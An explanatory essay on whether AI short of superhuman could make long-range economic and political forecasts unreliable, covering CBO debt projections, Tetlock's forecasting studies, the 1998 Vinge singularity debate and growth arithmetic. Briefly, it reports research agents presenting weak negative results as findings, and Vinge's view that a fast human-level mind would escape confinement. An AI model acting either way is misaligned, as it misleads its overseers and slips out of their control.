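# Whether AI Short of Superhuman Could Make Long-Range Forecasts Unreliable

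## What long-range forecasts are and how accurate they have been

A long-range forecast is a prediction about something ten or more years ahead. Governments need such forecasts to set pension ages and plan power stations, and companies need them before they build a plant meant to run for thirty years. Most of these forecasts assume that whatever produced the data so far will go on producing it in much the same way. Artificial intelligence could make that assumption false. A well-known claim is that nobody can forecast what happens after machines outthink people at almost everything. A weaker claim is that AI well short of that level, which could arrive sooner, might by itself make forecasts of the economy, technology and society much less reliable.

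The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does the budget arithmetic for Congress, makes long-range forecasts of the American federal debt. Its baseline, or central projection, assumes that current laws and trends continue. Auerbach and Gale (2026) report in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* that the baseline has debt rising from 99% of GDP to 175% in 2056. Their own projection, which assumes Congress extends temporary tax cuts and maintains government services, reaches 211%.

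Even without being better than people at everything, AI could push the true figure away from either number, most directly by changing productivity growth. CBO (2026) already expects productivity to grow somewhat faster as businesses adopt generative AI, but the effect could be larger or smaller than it assumes, and small differences add up. In an earlier exercise, CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* projected that debt in 2053 would be 137% of GDP if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year than in the baseline, and 228% if it grew half a point slower. The baseline figure was 181%, according to *CBO's Alternative Long-Term Budget Projections*, a summary by the fiscal watchdog CRFB. AI might also raise interest rates, if companies borrow heavily to build data centres. It might shift income from wages to profits, which the government taxes differently,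 or help people live longer and so draw pensions for more years.

### Three meanings of "unreliable"

A forecast can be unreliable in several senses, and AI could make forecasts unreliable in one sense without the others. Suppose a careful forecaster in a world without AI gives an 80% probability that the debt in 2056 will be between 140% and 210% of GDP (these figures are invented). Statisticians call a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome a prediction interval. If the forecaster is good, about eight in ten of these 80% intervals will contain the outcome.

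If AI doubles the spread of likely outcomes and errors follow a bell curve, the calibrated 80% interval becomes 105% to 245%. The forecast is less precise and less useful to a finance ministry, but eight in ten such intervals will still contain the actual outcome. This need for a wider interval is the mildest sense of "unreliable."

Suppose instead that the forecaster does not notice the change and keeps publishing 140% to 210% as an 80% interval. On the same bell curve, that interval now contains the true value only about 48% of the time. The forecast is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often the events happen. A user cannot detect this from a single forecast, and with thirty-year forecasts the forecaster cannot detect it until thirty years have passed.

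The most severe meaning is that no useful forecast is possible, so that nobody would have reason to act differently for having one. Making that exact takes a score. The usual one for events that either happen or don't is the Brier score. Take the probability *f* that the forecaster gave, subtract *x*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result:

(*f* − *x*)²

The overall score is the average across all the forecasts, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

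Imagine ten countries that might acquire nuclear weapons in the next 25 years, of which two eventually do. A forecaster who gives every country 20% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, but has told nobody which countries to watch. Another gives 70% to the two that go nuclear and 5% to the other eight, and scores 0.02. Oddly, this much better forecaster is slightly worse calibrated, since everything rated at 70% in fact happened. The Brier score allows for both qualities, because it splits into parts:

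Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is (here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), and no forecaster can change it. Resolution measures how well a forecaster distinguishes cases where the event will happen from cases where it won't. Forecasting 20% for every country has a resolution of zero. If even the best forecaster could do no better, there would be no useful forecasts about particular countries. The overall rate of 20% would still be worth knowing, unless AI made that a guess too.

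The remedies differ as well. A forecaster who knows that uncertainty has grown can widen the interval, but needs a track record to find and correct miscalibration. Where no useful forecast exists, planners can still test a plan against scenarios, which are descriptions of how events might unfold, with or without probabilities.

### Moderate and superhuman AI

Moderate AI matches or beats people at some tasks, a few of them by a wide margin, but not at nearly all cognitive work. Superhuman AI is better than people at nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is moderate AI because it is better than people only at chess.

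The systems of late 2026 do not fit the definition neatly, since they have proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They still fail at other kinds of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a long task by itself. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

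The agents proposed ideas close to those of the human authors, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic data sets and wrote up weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Repeating one question with a different company's model gave similar results. Two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew a machine had written the papers, and newer models have come out since. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports something similar from a narrower test by the research institute Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

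By contrast, AI agents can outperform human researchers when they have a measurable score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

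Ordinary office work falls in between. Epoch AI's staff tried the leading models on their own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the average score was 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The Remote Labor Index measures the share of online freelance projects an AI system can complete from start to finish. The best result on it rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

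The systems of late 2026 fail five freelance projects out of six, so they are not better than people at nearly all cognitive work. They therefore count as moderate AI, though at the upper end, and may not stay there for long if the freelance results keep improving at the same pace. A forecast made now for 2040 could well cover some years of moderate AI and some of superhuman AI. The narrower question is how much less reliable the moderate years alone could make such a forecast.

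### Why past exercises teach so little

AI can make long-range forecasts unreliable only to the extent that they were reliable before, and that is hard to establish. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how accurate such forecasts have been. The work was for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes forecasts about its own grants ten or more years ahead. Most of the arguments Muehlhauser found were anecdotal, with believers in long-range forecasting listing prescient predictions and sceptics listing embarrassing ones. The systematic studies were not much more informative.

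Vagueness is the most obvious problem in judging whether a forecast came true. In 1964 some forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet first fit that description in quite different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources available for checking it gave substantially different figures, and one of them covered only people aged 15 and over.

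Forecasters also rarely attached probabilities to their forecasts, so nobody can measure their calibration. Few exercises allow a comparison with a naive method, such as extending the trend in a straight line, so a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy. Incentives for accuracy were weak, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people behind the most prominent exercises nor their funders ever went back to check the forecasts. When one method did beat another, the studies were seldom designed to show why. Even a sound result might not apply to forecasters with different training and questions.

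Muehlhauser then commissioned a new study of at least 400 old long-range forecasts and described its problems in a long footnote. The scorers read every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the scorers marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. A 1978 forecast that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990 also counted as a failure. The actual figure was 58.5%, but employment had first reached 55% in 1985, which was too early under the scoring rule.

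The most pessimistic result in the field comes from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, cited in Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), which found evidence that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses. There is reason to be cautious about this result. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the study's model of random guessing, or by the model in the commissioned study, which followed the same approach.

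The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project collected probabilities from specialists on elections, growth rates, wars and other subjects. The scores, which Muehlhauser looked up, show that the experts were not very accurate at short range and only a little less accurate at longer range. Their probabilities missed the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and about 16 points for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from roughly 16% to 13%. Tetlock has written that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which suggests a larger decline than these scores show.

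Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. About a year before a question closed, their forecasts were much better than chance and roughly as accurate as they were at four months, while ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. These results don't show how accurate superforecasters would be a decade ahead.

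### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Some of Tetlock's early questions had 25-year horizons and could be scored by 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts on two subjects, nuclear proliferation and changes of national borders. They chose these because both move slowly. Between 5% and 25% of the cases could be expected to change over 25 years, few enough to make forecasting feasible but enough to leave something to predict.

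Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, they estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Fifteen participants counted as specialists on proliferation and nine as specialists on borders. Conditions were poor, because forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in whole tenths. They rounded the smallest probabilities down to zero, so 65% of all answers were zero.

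India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006. Counting both rounds of questions, that made 5 changes in 42 cases, or 12%. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, or 23%. The average Brier scores, where lower is better, were as follows.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear proliferation** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
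| Always predicting the average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Border change and secession** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always predicting the average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Always predicting the average rate has an unfair advantage over forecasters, because the rate is calculated from what later happened, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997. Even so, proliferation specialists had half the rule's error at 25 years. They had assigned an average probability of 72% to the cases of proliferation that occurred within that time and 9% to those that did not. On border changes, forecasters did only slightly better than the rule, and specialists did no better than anyone else. They gave 37% to the changes that occurred and 14%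 to those that did not.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, added another measure, the area under the curve. This is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that happened than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For proliferation specialists it slipped from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while on borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The paper adopts one commentator's explanation, that the two subjects differ in causal regularity. Building a bomb takes known technical means and leaders who think it worth the sanctions, and a specialist can check for both, whereas borders move for too many unrelated reasons to check in this way.

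The study's small size is one reason to be cautious about its results. Another is that, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, they asked "easy questions in a placid period of history". In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, by 0.85 to 0.73, across their 10- and 25-year forecasts.

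There is a similar weakness in how the good forecasters reasoned. If an event has probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

so a risk of 1% a year grows to 63% over a century. Most people adjusted too little for the longer horizons. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula, and they were also the more accurate. But the formula holds only while *f* stays the same from one period to the next. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that forecasters who reason this way are more exposed when the underlying rates become volatile, and may be trading accuracy in a turbulent future for accuracy in a steady one. If AI changed the rates themselves, these are the people whose forecasts would suffer most.

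### How much there was to lose

Long-range forecasts on some subjects have little accuracy for AI to reduce. In Tetlock's original project, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and the main economic indicators, even a few years ahead, so AI could hardly make a ten-year forecast of who will govern a country any worse. Forecasts of border changes have a little more accuracy to lose. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of error between 5 and 25 years and extended it. On the extended curve, border forecasts became no better than a coin toss just after 50 years. Proliferation specialists' forecasts were still comfortably better than chance at 100 years, though extending the curve that far may not be reliable.

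The worry that AI could make long-range forecasts unreliable therefore applies to forecasts of quantities that change slowly and for reasons people understand. Proliferation is the best-documented example, and population is probably another. Muehlhauser lists a precise forecast from 1980 that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which was within about 5% of the actual figure.

A thirty-year debt projection depends on both easier and harder quantities to predict. The population ages slowly, and forecasters can predict most of that ageing because the pensioners of 2056 are already alive. Productivity, interest rates and the decisions of Congress are much harder to predict. CBO reviewed the deficit and debt projections it made from 1984 to 2023 and found that the longer-term ones were less accurate than the shorter-term ones and, on the whole, too high. Uncertainty about the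 debt was already large before forecasters had to account for AI, and much of it came from uncertainty about economic growth.

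## Vinge's claim that superhuman intelligence blocks prediction

The best-known argument that AI will end long-range forecasting comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the "Singularity". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list. Hanson introduced the exchange in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Only some steps of Vinge's argument require a superhuman mind, and the rest would work with much less intelligence.

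### Vinge's argument

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) started from the very steady improvement in computer hardware over previous decades. Largely by extending that trend, he concluded that minds greater than human would exist within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought they might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people linked so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or from biologists improving the human brain.

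Greater minds would then speed up progress, partly by creating still greater minds at shorter and shorter intervals. Vinge supported this with an analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because the trials have to take place in the world itself. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that simulated such trials even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals.

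Vinge wrote that at that point "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said science fiction writers had already met "an opaque wall across the future". They used to set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans.

A process can be very fast and still predictable, so Vinge's argument also depends on greater minds thinking in ways that people cannot follow. Apart from the comparison with animals, his main support for this is a distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He believed that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about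 strong superhumanity.

### What would not be enough

The word "singularity" predates Vinge's essay. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thought von Neumann meant only normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this idea from Gunther Stent, a biologist who had predicted the end of progress in 1969. Vinge expected that if machines never matched the brain, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. That world might well be easier to forecast than the twentieth century.

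Vinge's essay is less clear about a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster. In his comment, Hanson took Vinge to allow that people might understand a future with such minds in it, but Vinge never quite said so in the essay. His passage on weak superhumanity is about whether people could keep such a mind confined, and he answered that it would soon find a way out. His analogy with animals also depends on how fast a mind can run simulations, and a faster human-like mind would have that speed. He tied the deepest unknowability to strong superhumanity, but he did not say that anything less would be foreseeable.

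Neither case is moderate AI. A human-equivalent mind running a million times faster would beat people at nearly all cognitive work, so it would be superhuman AI. In the world of normal progress, machines cannot take over design. The AI of late 2026 proves famous theorems but fails most freelance jobs, and Vinge's essay hardly considers AI with such uneven abilities. He came closest when he listed symptoms to expect before the Singularity, such as the automation of higher and higher jobs and the faster spread of ideas. In the mid-1960s he had found it easy to think of ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

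### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in the 1998 discussion that "the singularity" could mean at least three things. Superintelligence is the claim that minds greater than human will exist, Verticality is the claim that progress will become extremely fast, and Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know what comes afterwards. Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even if the other two were true. He argued that if it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell what present actions would lead to.

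Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, economic reasoning would let us predict some of their behaviour. Because people would create these minds, they could influence what the minds valued, and a mind with enough power would reshape the world to fit its values. The future might therefore run along one of a few "tracks", each ending in the state that is best according to some plausible value. Bostrom admitted that working out what that state would look like could be very hard.

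The future would follow such tracks only if AI had superhuman power. Moderate AI could not force the world into any final state, and people and companies with conflicting aims would keep pulling it in different directions. If Bostrom is right, the distant future after superhuman AI might be easier to predict in outline than the decades before such AI. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) makes a similar point about time in general, and gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour may be hard to predict, but who will predictably be at her destination after five.

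Verticality matters more for moderate AI, because progress could become very fast without superhuman minds. Bostrom's example was advanced nanotechnology, in which machines build things molecule by molecule. Progress would be very fast by 1998 standards, but the design problems would be so large that it would take several years before most goods were made this way. He did not count this as a singularity. Vinge agreed, and expected progress to level off once the tools became too complex to manage. But a change that takes several years is still sudden to someone forecasting twenty years ahead.

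### Whether people could understand greater minds

Vinge compared people trying to understand a superhuman mind to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem unable to think abstractly. He argued that people can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of a much more capable one. One person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already run systems that no member fully understands.

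The programmer Hal Finney added that even insects predict people fairly well, at the level of detail that matters to an insect. A butterfly that avoids large animals has a crude but useful model of a person with a net. By the same reasoning, people might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds but miss nearly everything of interest.

Vinge had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, that superhuman minds are unknowable, but he defended a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. He had also come to find it more plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He had meant "singularity" partly as a metaphor from physics and mathematics, for a place where a smooth,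 simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed.

The goldfish dispute is about whether people could follow the thoughts of a superhuman mind, a question that doesn't arise for a system that does freelance work badly. But a simple model of the economy can fail for many reasons besides the arrival of a mind beyond human understanding. Vinge's milder version therefore doesn't depend on AI being beyond human understanding, which was the reason superhuman intelligence seemed necessary.

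### Speed and the institutions that limit it

Hanson also attacked the idea that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones ever faster. Some people, he wrote, picture an engineer who redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, and they assume that the task stays equally hard each time. Suppose the first improvement takes a month. The next takes 1/1.01 of a month, because the engineer is 1% quicker, and infinitely many improvements take

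1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months

so intelligence becomes infinite in under eight and a half years. If each improvement is also 1% harder than the one before, every one takes a full month, and after 101 months the engineer is only about 2.7 times as smart.

Hanson thought tasks do get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Average IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, because chips became harder to design. Bostrom later accepted that an explosion requires intelligence to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Vinge had never claimed that anything would become infinite.

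This arithmetic does not change when the engineer passes human level. It applies to any system that helps to improve itself, including one that does only part of the work. Moderate AI could therefore speed up progress, but the same growing difficulty could cancel the speedup.

During the open debate, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and questioned his timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree the world might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected that change over a few years. As far as Hanson could tell, the argument was that progress speeds up when processors do. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and had barely accelerated in the century when computers became vastly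 faster. Finney suggested that computers had so far been too weak to matter. If so, their effect would depend on their total power and on how well they solve problems, and it could begin before any machine was superhuman.

The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their slower pace. As evidence, he pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar argument in physics terms, saying that a simple "resistive term" removes any singularity.

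If institutions can slow down a superintelligence, they can also slow down moderate AI, so More's argument counts against early disruption. But he expected progress to accelerate beyond anything people were used to. A forecaster who extends the old trend through such a surge will be wrong, and even predicting the surge requires guessing how long institutions will delay it. Vinge still thought the transition would be extremely fast, although he hoped for a slow one, which he said would be much safer.

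### Predictions with unequal probabilities

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". Prediction, he argued, does not require certainty, only that we consider some possible futures more probable than others. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence supported a very high probability that he would.

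This definition works for any cause of uncertainty, and it makes predictability a matter of degree. On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated forecaster who gives a probability *p* can expect a Brier score of

*p*(1 − *p*)

which is 0.09 for a probability of 90%, 0.21 for 70% and 0.2475 for 55%. Even odds would score 0.25. All three forecasters are predicting by Nielsen's test, although the last is almost no use to anyone. So Vinge could be wrong about unknowability and forecasts could still lose most of their value. Nielsen himself wrote that predictions might become "much less reliable than before".

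Nielsen's most secure predictions concerned what no mind could do. For example, signals faster than light would allow messages to the past, so they are very probably impossible. Such limits apply to both moderate and superhuman AI, but they are little help in projecting debt. Nielsen was unsure about social, political and economic institutions, because these are hard to forecast even without AI. He also thought that superhuman machines might take over some areas of life and leave others alone, and that people would then be as predictable in those other areas as before. Moderate AI is even more likely to affect some areas and not others, because its abilities are uneven by definition.

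### A horizon that depends on the observer

The futurist Alexander Chislenko thought that, for most people, the Singularity had already arrived by 1998. Nobody could model how ideas, technology and society together shaped civilisation, he argued, and a future with more and smarter machines would look about as confusing. Forecasts of population or oil prices might be fairly accurate, but he thought they no longer measured what mattered. Futurists had been excited by population, energy use, space travel and computer power in turn, each just before its growth slowed. To show the problem with extending a trend without understanding its causes, he recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

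Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon's position depends on who is looking. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, had proposed "the horizon" for the same reason. He noted that if the Singularity is the point where prediction becomes meaningless, it doesn't occur for anyone who finds a way to make a meaningful prediction. Michael Lorrey, quoted by den Otter (1998) in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, went further and said that nobody would ever reach the Singularity, because people's intelligence would grow as they approached it and let them see farther ahead.

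Chislenko's argument doesn't depend on superhuman minds, so it best supports the idea that moderate AI could make forecasts unreliable. But its conclusion is too broad. Most people's confusion is weak evidence of how well the best forecasters can do, as Tetlock's proliferation specialists showed. A pension system depends on population forecasts, even though they may not capture the progress of civilisation. Vinge accepted that people fixate on whatever is about to peak, but thought computer power deserved special attention because it might lead to superhuman intelligence.

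### A wall or a fog

Hanson saw "no sharp horizon, blocking all view of things beyond". He wrote that foresight fades into "a fog of possibilities", as it always has, and that new kinds of minds might thicken the fog somewhat. If foresight does fade gradually, moderate AI could make forecasts less reliable, which it would not do if only superhuman intelligence blocked prediction.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 projects the federal debt for 2046 and puts the chance that superhuman AI arrives before then at 30% (an invented figure). If superhuman AI makes prediction impossible, the projection is worthless in that 30% of cases and unaffected in the other 70%. The forecaster can therefore publish a conditional forecast, which applies only if superhuman AI has not arrived by 2046. On this view, moderate AI can change when superhuman AI arrives, but it does not affect forecasts for the years before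 that.

If prediction becomes harder gradually, assuming there is no superhuman AI does not keep the forecast reliable, because moderate AI may have made the debt harder to predict even in the 70% of cases where that assumption holds. This slow change is easier to miss than the arrival of a superhuman mind, and if the forecaster misses it, the published intervals will be too narrow.

For prediction to fail abruptly, superhuman intelligence would also have to arrive suddenly. In 2003 notes to a reprint of his essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) contrasted a "hard takeoff" lasting a few hundred hours with a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff would leave much more room for planning. Foresight would presumably fade over the same decades, so even on Vinge's account the loss could be gradual. Sandberg's *An overview of models of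 technological singularity* distinguishes nine meanings of "technological singularity". Under his definition of a "prediction horizon", either superhuman intelligence or rapid change can cause one.

Prediction could also become harder before the point where Vinge thought it would become impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most enthusiastic of the commentators in 1998, expected a final transformation that might take a fraction of a second, but he expected a slower stage first. It would start when a mind better than any human's in at least one area "begins complicating history", with faster progress, rising wealth and torn "social fabrics". He probably had enhanced people in mind more than machines, but his description closely fits moderate AI. He thought this stage could last a generation, about as long as the period CBO's debt projections cover.

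## How uncertainty about growth adds up over decades

A forecast of an economy thirty years ahead depends mainly on the average growth rate. An economy that starts at 100 and grows by 1.7% a year reaches 166 after thirty years. At 2.5% it reaches 210, and at 3.5% it reaches 281, which are 26.5% and 69% larger than the result at 1.7%. All three rates are plausible for the United States. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.7% as the typical long-run baseline, 2.5% as the median answer in its own survey, and 3.5% as what economists expect if AI progresses rapidly.

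If the economy of 2056 turned out 26.5% larger than CBO assumes and nothing else changed, the federal debt would be 138% of GDP instead of 175%. In practice, faster growth would also bring in more tax revenue and probably raise interest rates. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, finds that GDP growth has by far the largest effect of any variable on projected deficits.

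### Why the average rate matters more than booms and recessions

Growth varies from year to year, and forecasters are also unsure of its long-run average. These two kinds of uncertainty build up at different speeds. Logarithms make this easy to see, because they turn repeated multiplication into addition. If *g* is the average growth rate and *ε* is the amount by which growth in a particular year departs from it, output after *T* years is

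ln *Y*(*T*) = ln *Y*(0) + *gT* + (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*_*T*)

Suppose the yearly departures are independent and each have a standard deviation of *σ*. Good years then partly cancel bad ones. Over *T* years, the variances add up to *σ*²*T*, so the standard deviation of the total is *σ*√*T*. It doubles only when the horizon quadruples.

A mistake about *g* never cancels, because the forecaster makes the same mistake in every year. If the forecaster's uncertainty about *g* has a standard deviation of *s*, it spreads the logarithm of output by *sT*, which doubles whenever the horizon doubles. Uncertainty about the average therefore starts smaller but eventually overtakes the effect of booms and recessions. The two are equal when *sT* = *σ*√*T*, or

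*T* = (*σ*/*s*)²

For example, if *σ* = 2 percentage points and *s* = 0.5 points, the crossing comes after (2/0.5)² = 16 years. The table gives the spread in log points, which are close to percentages for small amounts. The combined columns assume the two kinds of uncertainty are independent, so the total is √(*σ*²*T* + *s*²*T*²).

| Years ahead | Booms and recessions | Unknown average, *s* = 0.5 | Combined | Combined if *s* = 1 |
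|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 17.9 |
| 30 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 18.6 | 31.9 |

The last column shows what would happen if AI doubled the uncertainty about average growth. The spread of one-year forecasts would grow by about 8%, which hardly anyone would notice, but the spread of thirty-year forecasts would grow by 72%. Assuming a bell curve, the 80% interval for output in thirty years runs from 21% below the central forecast to 27% above it without the doubling, and from 34% below to 51% above with it. If the uncertainty did double, the original interval would have only about a 54% chance of containing the outcome.

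Estimating a new average growth rate would take many years of data. The average of *n* years of growth figures has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*, so with *σ* = 2 it takes 16 years to bring the standard error down to half a point. By then, more than half of a thirty-year forecast period has passed.

Real economies don't follow this formula exactly. They sometimes return to their earlier growth path after a recession, and then booms and recessions matter even less over thirty years than in the table. The formula also treats the unknown growth rate as fixed for the whole period, which is a bigger simplification. If AI raises growth for only ten years, uncertainty about its effect stops accumulating after ten years.

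### The same formula with different inputs

Many estimates of AI's effect on growth rest on the same short formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The gain is in total factor productivity, the output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, derived the formula from Hulten's theorem. The formula holds if AI works by making existing tasks cheaper.

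*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate. He assumed that AI could do 20% of American tasks and that automating them would be profitable within ten years in 23% of those cases, or 4.6% of all tasks. Companies would save 27% of the labour cost of each automated task. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%, and because labour is only part of a task's cost, the estimated gain was 0.71% over the decade. Acemoglu later revised this to 0.66%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He suspected that even this was too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

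In the same year Aghion and Bunel, in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the research on each input. Their median estimate was 0.68 points a year, about ten times his. *Ignore the doomsayers*, by Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, gives the full range as 0.07 to 1.24 points, with Acemoglu's figure at the bottom. Aghion and Bunel also made estimates without task data, by assuming that AI would raise productivity as much as earlier technologies had. Their estimate was 0.8 points a year based on the digital boom in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 based on the electrification of Europe in the 1920s.

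Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret ratings of tasks, rather than about AI itself. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, an estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) put the exposed share of the economy at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure, using task ratings from the same researchers Acemoglu relied on. The ratings sort tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do, and the middle category, for tasks where AI could do 50% to 90%, has a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took that score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, which put the whole category just below his threshold, while Arnon assumed AI could do 70%.

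Arnon kept the assumption that automation would be profitable for 23% of exposed tasks, at least initially, and assumed labour savings of 25%, rising to 40% over the coming decades. Arnon's estimate was that GDP would be 1.5% higher in 2035 than without AI, which is roughly double the gain Acemoglu estimated but still small.

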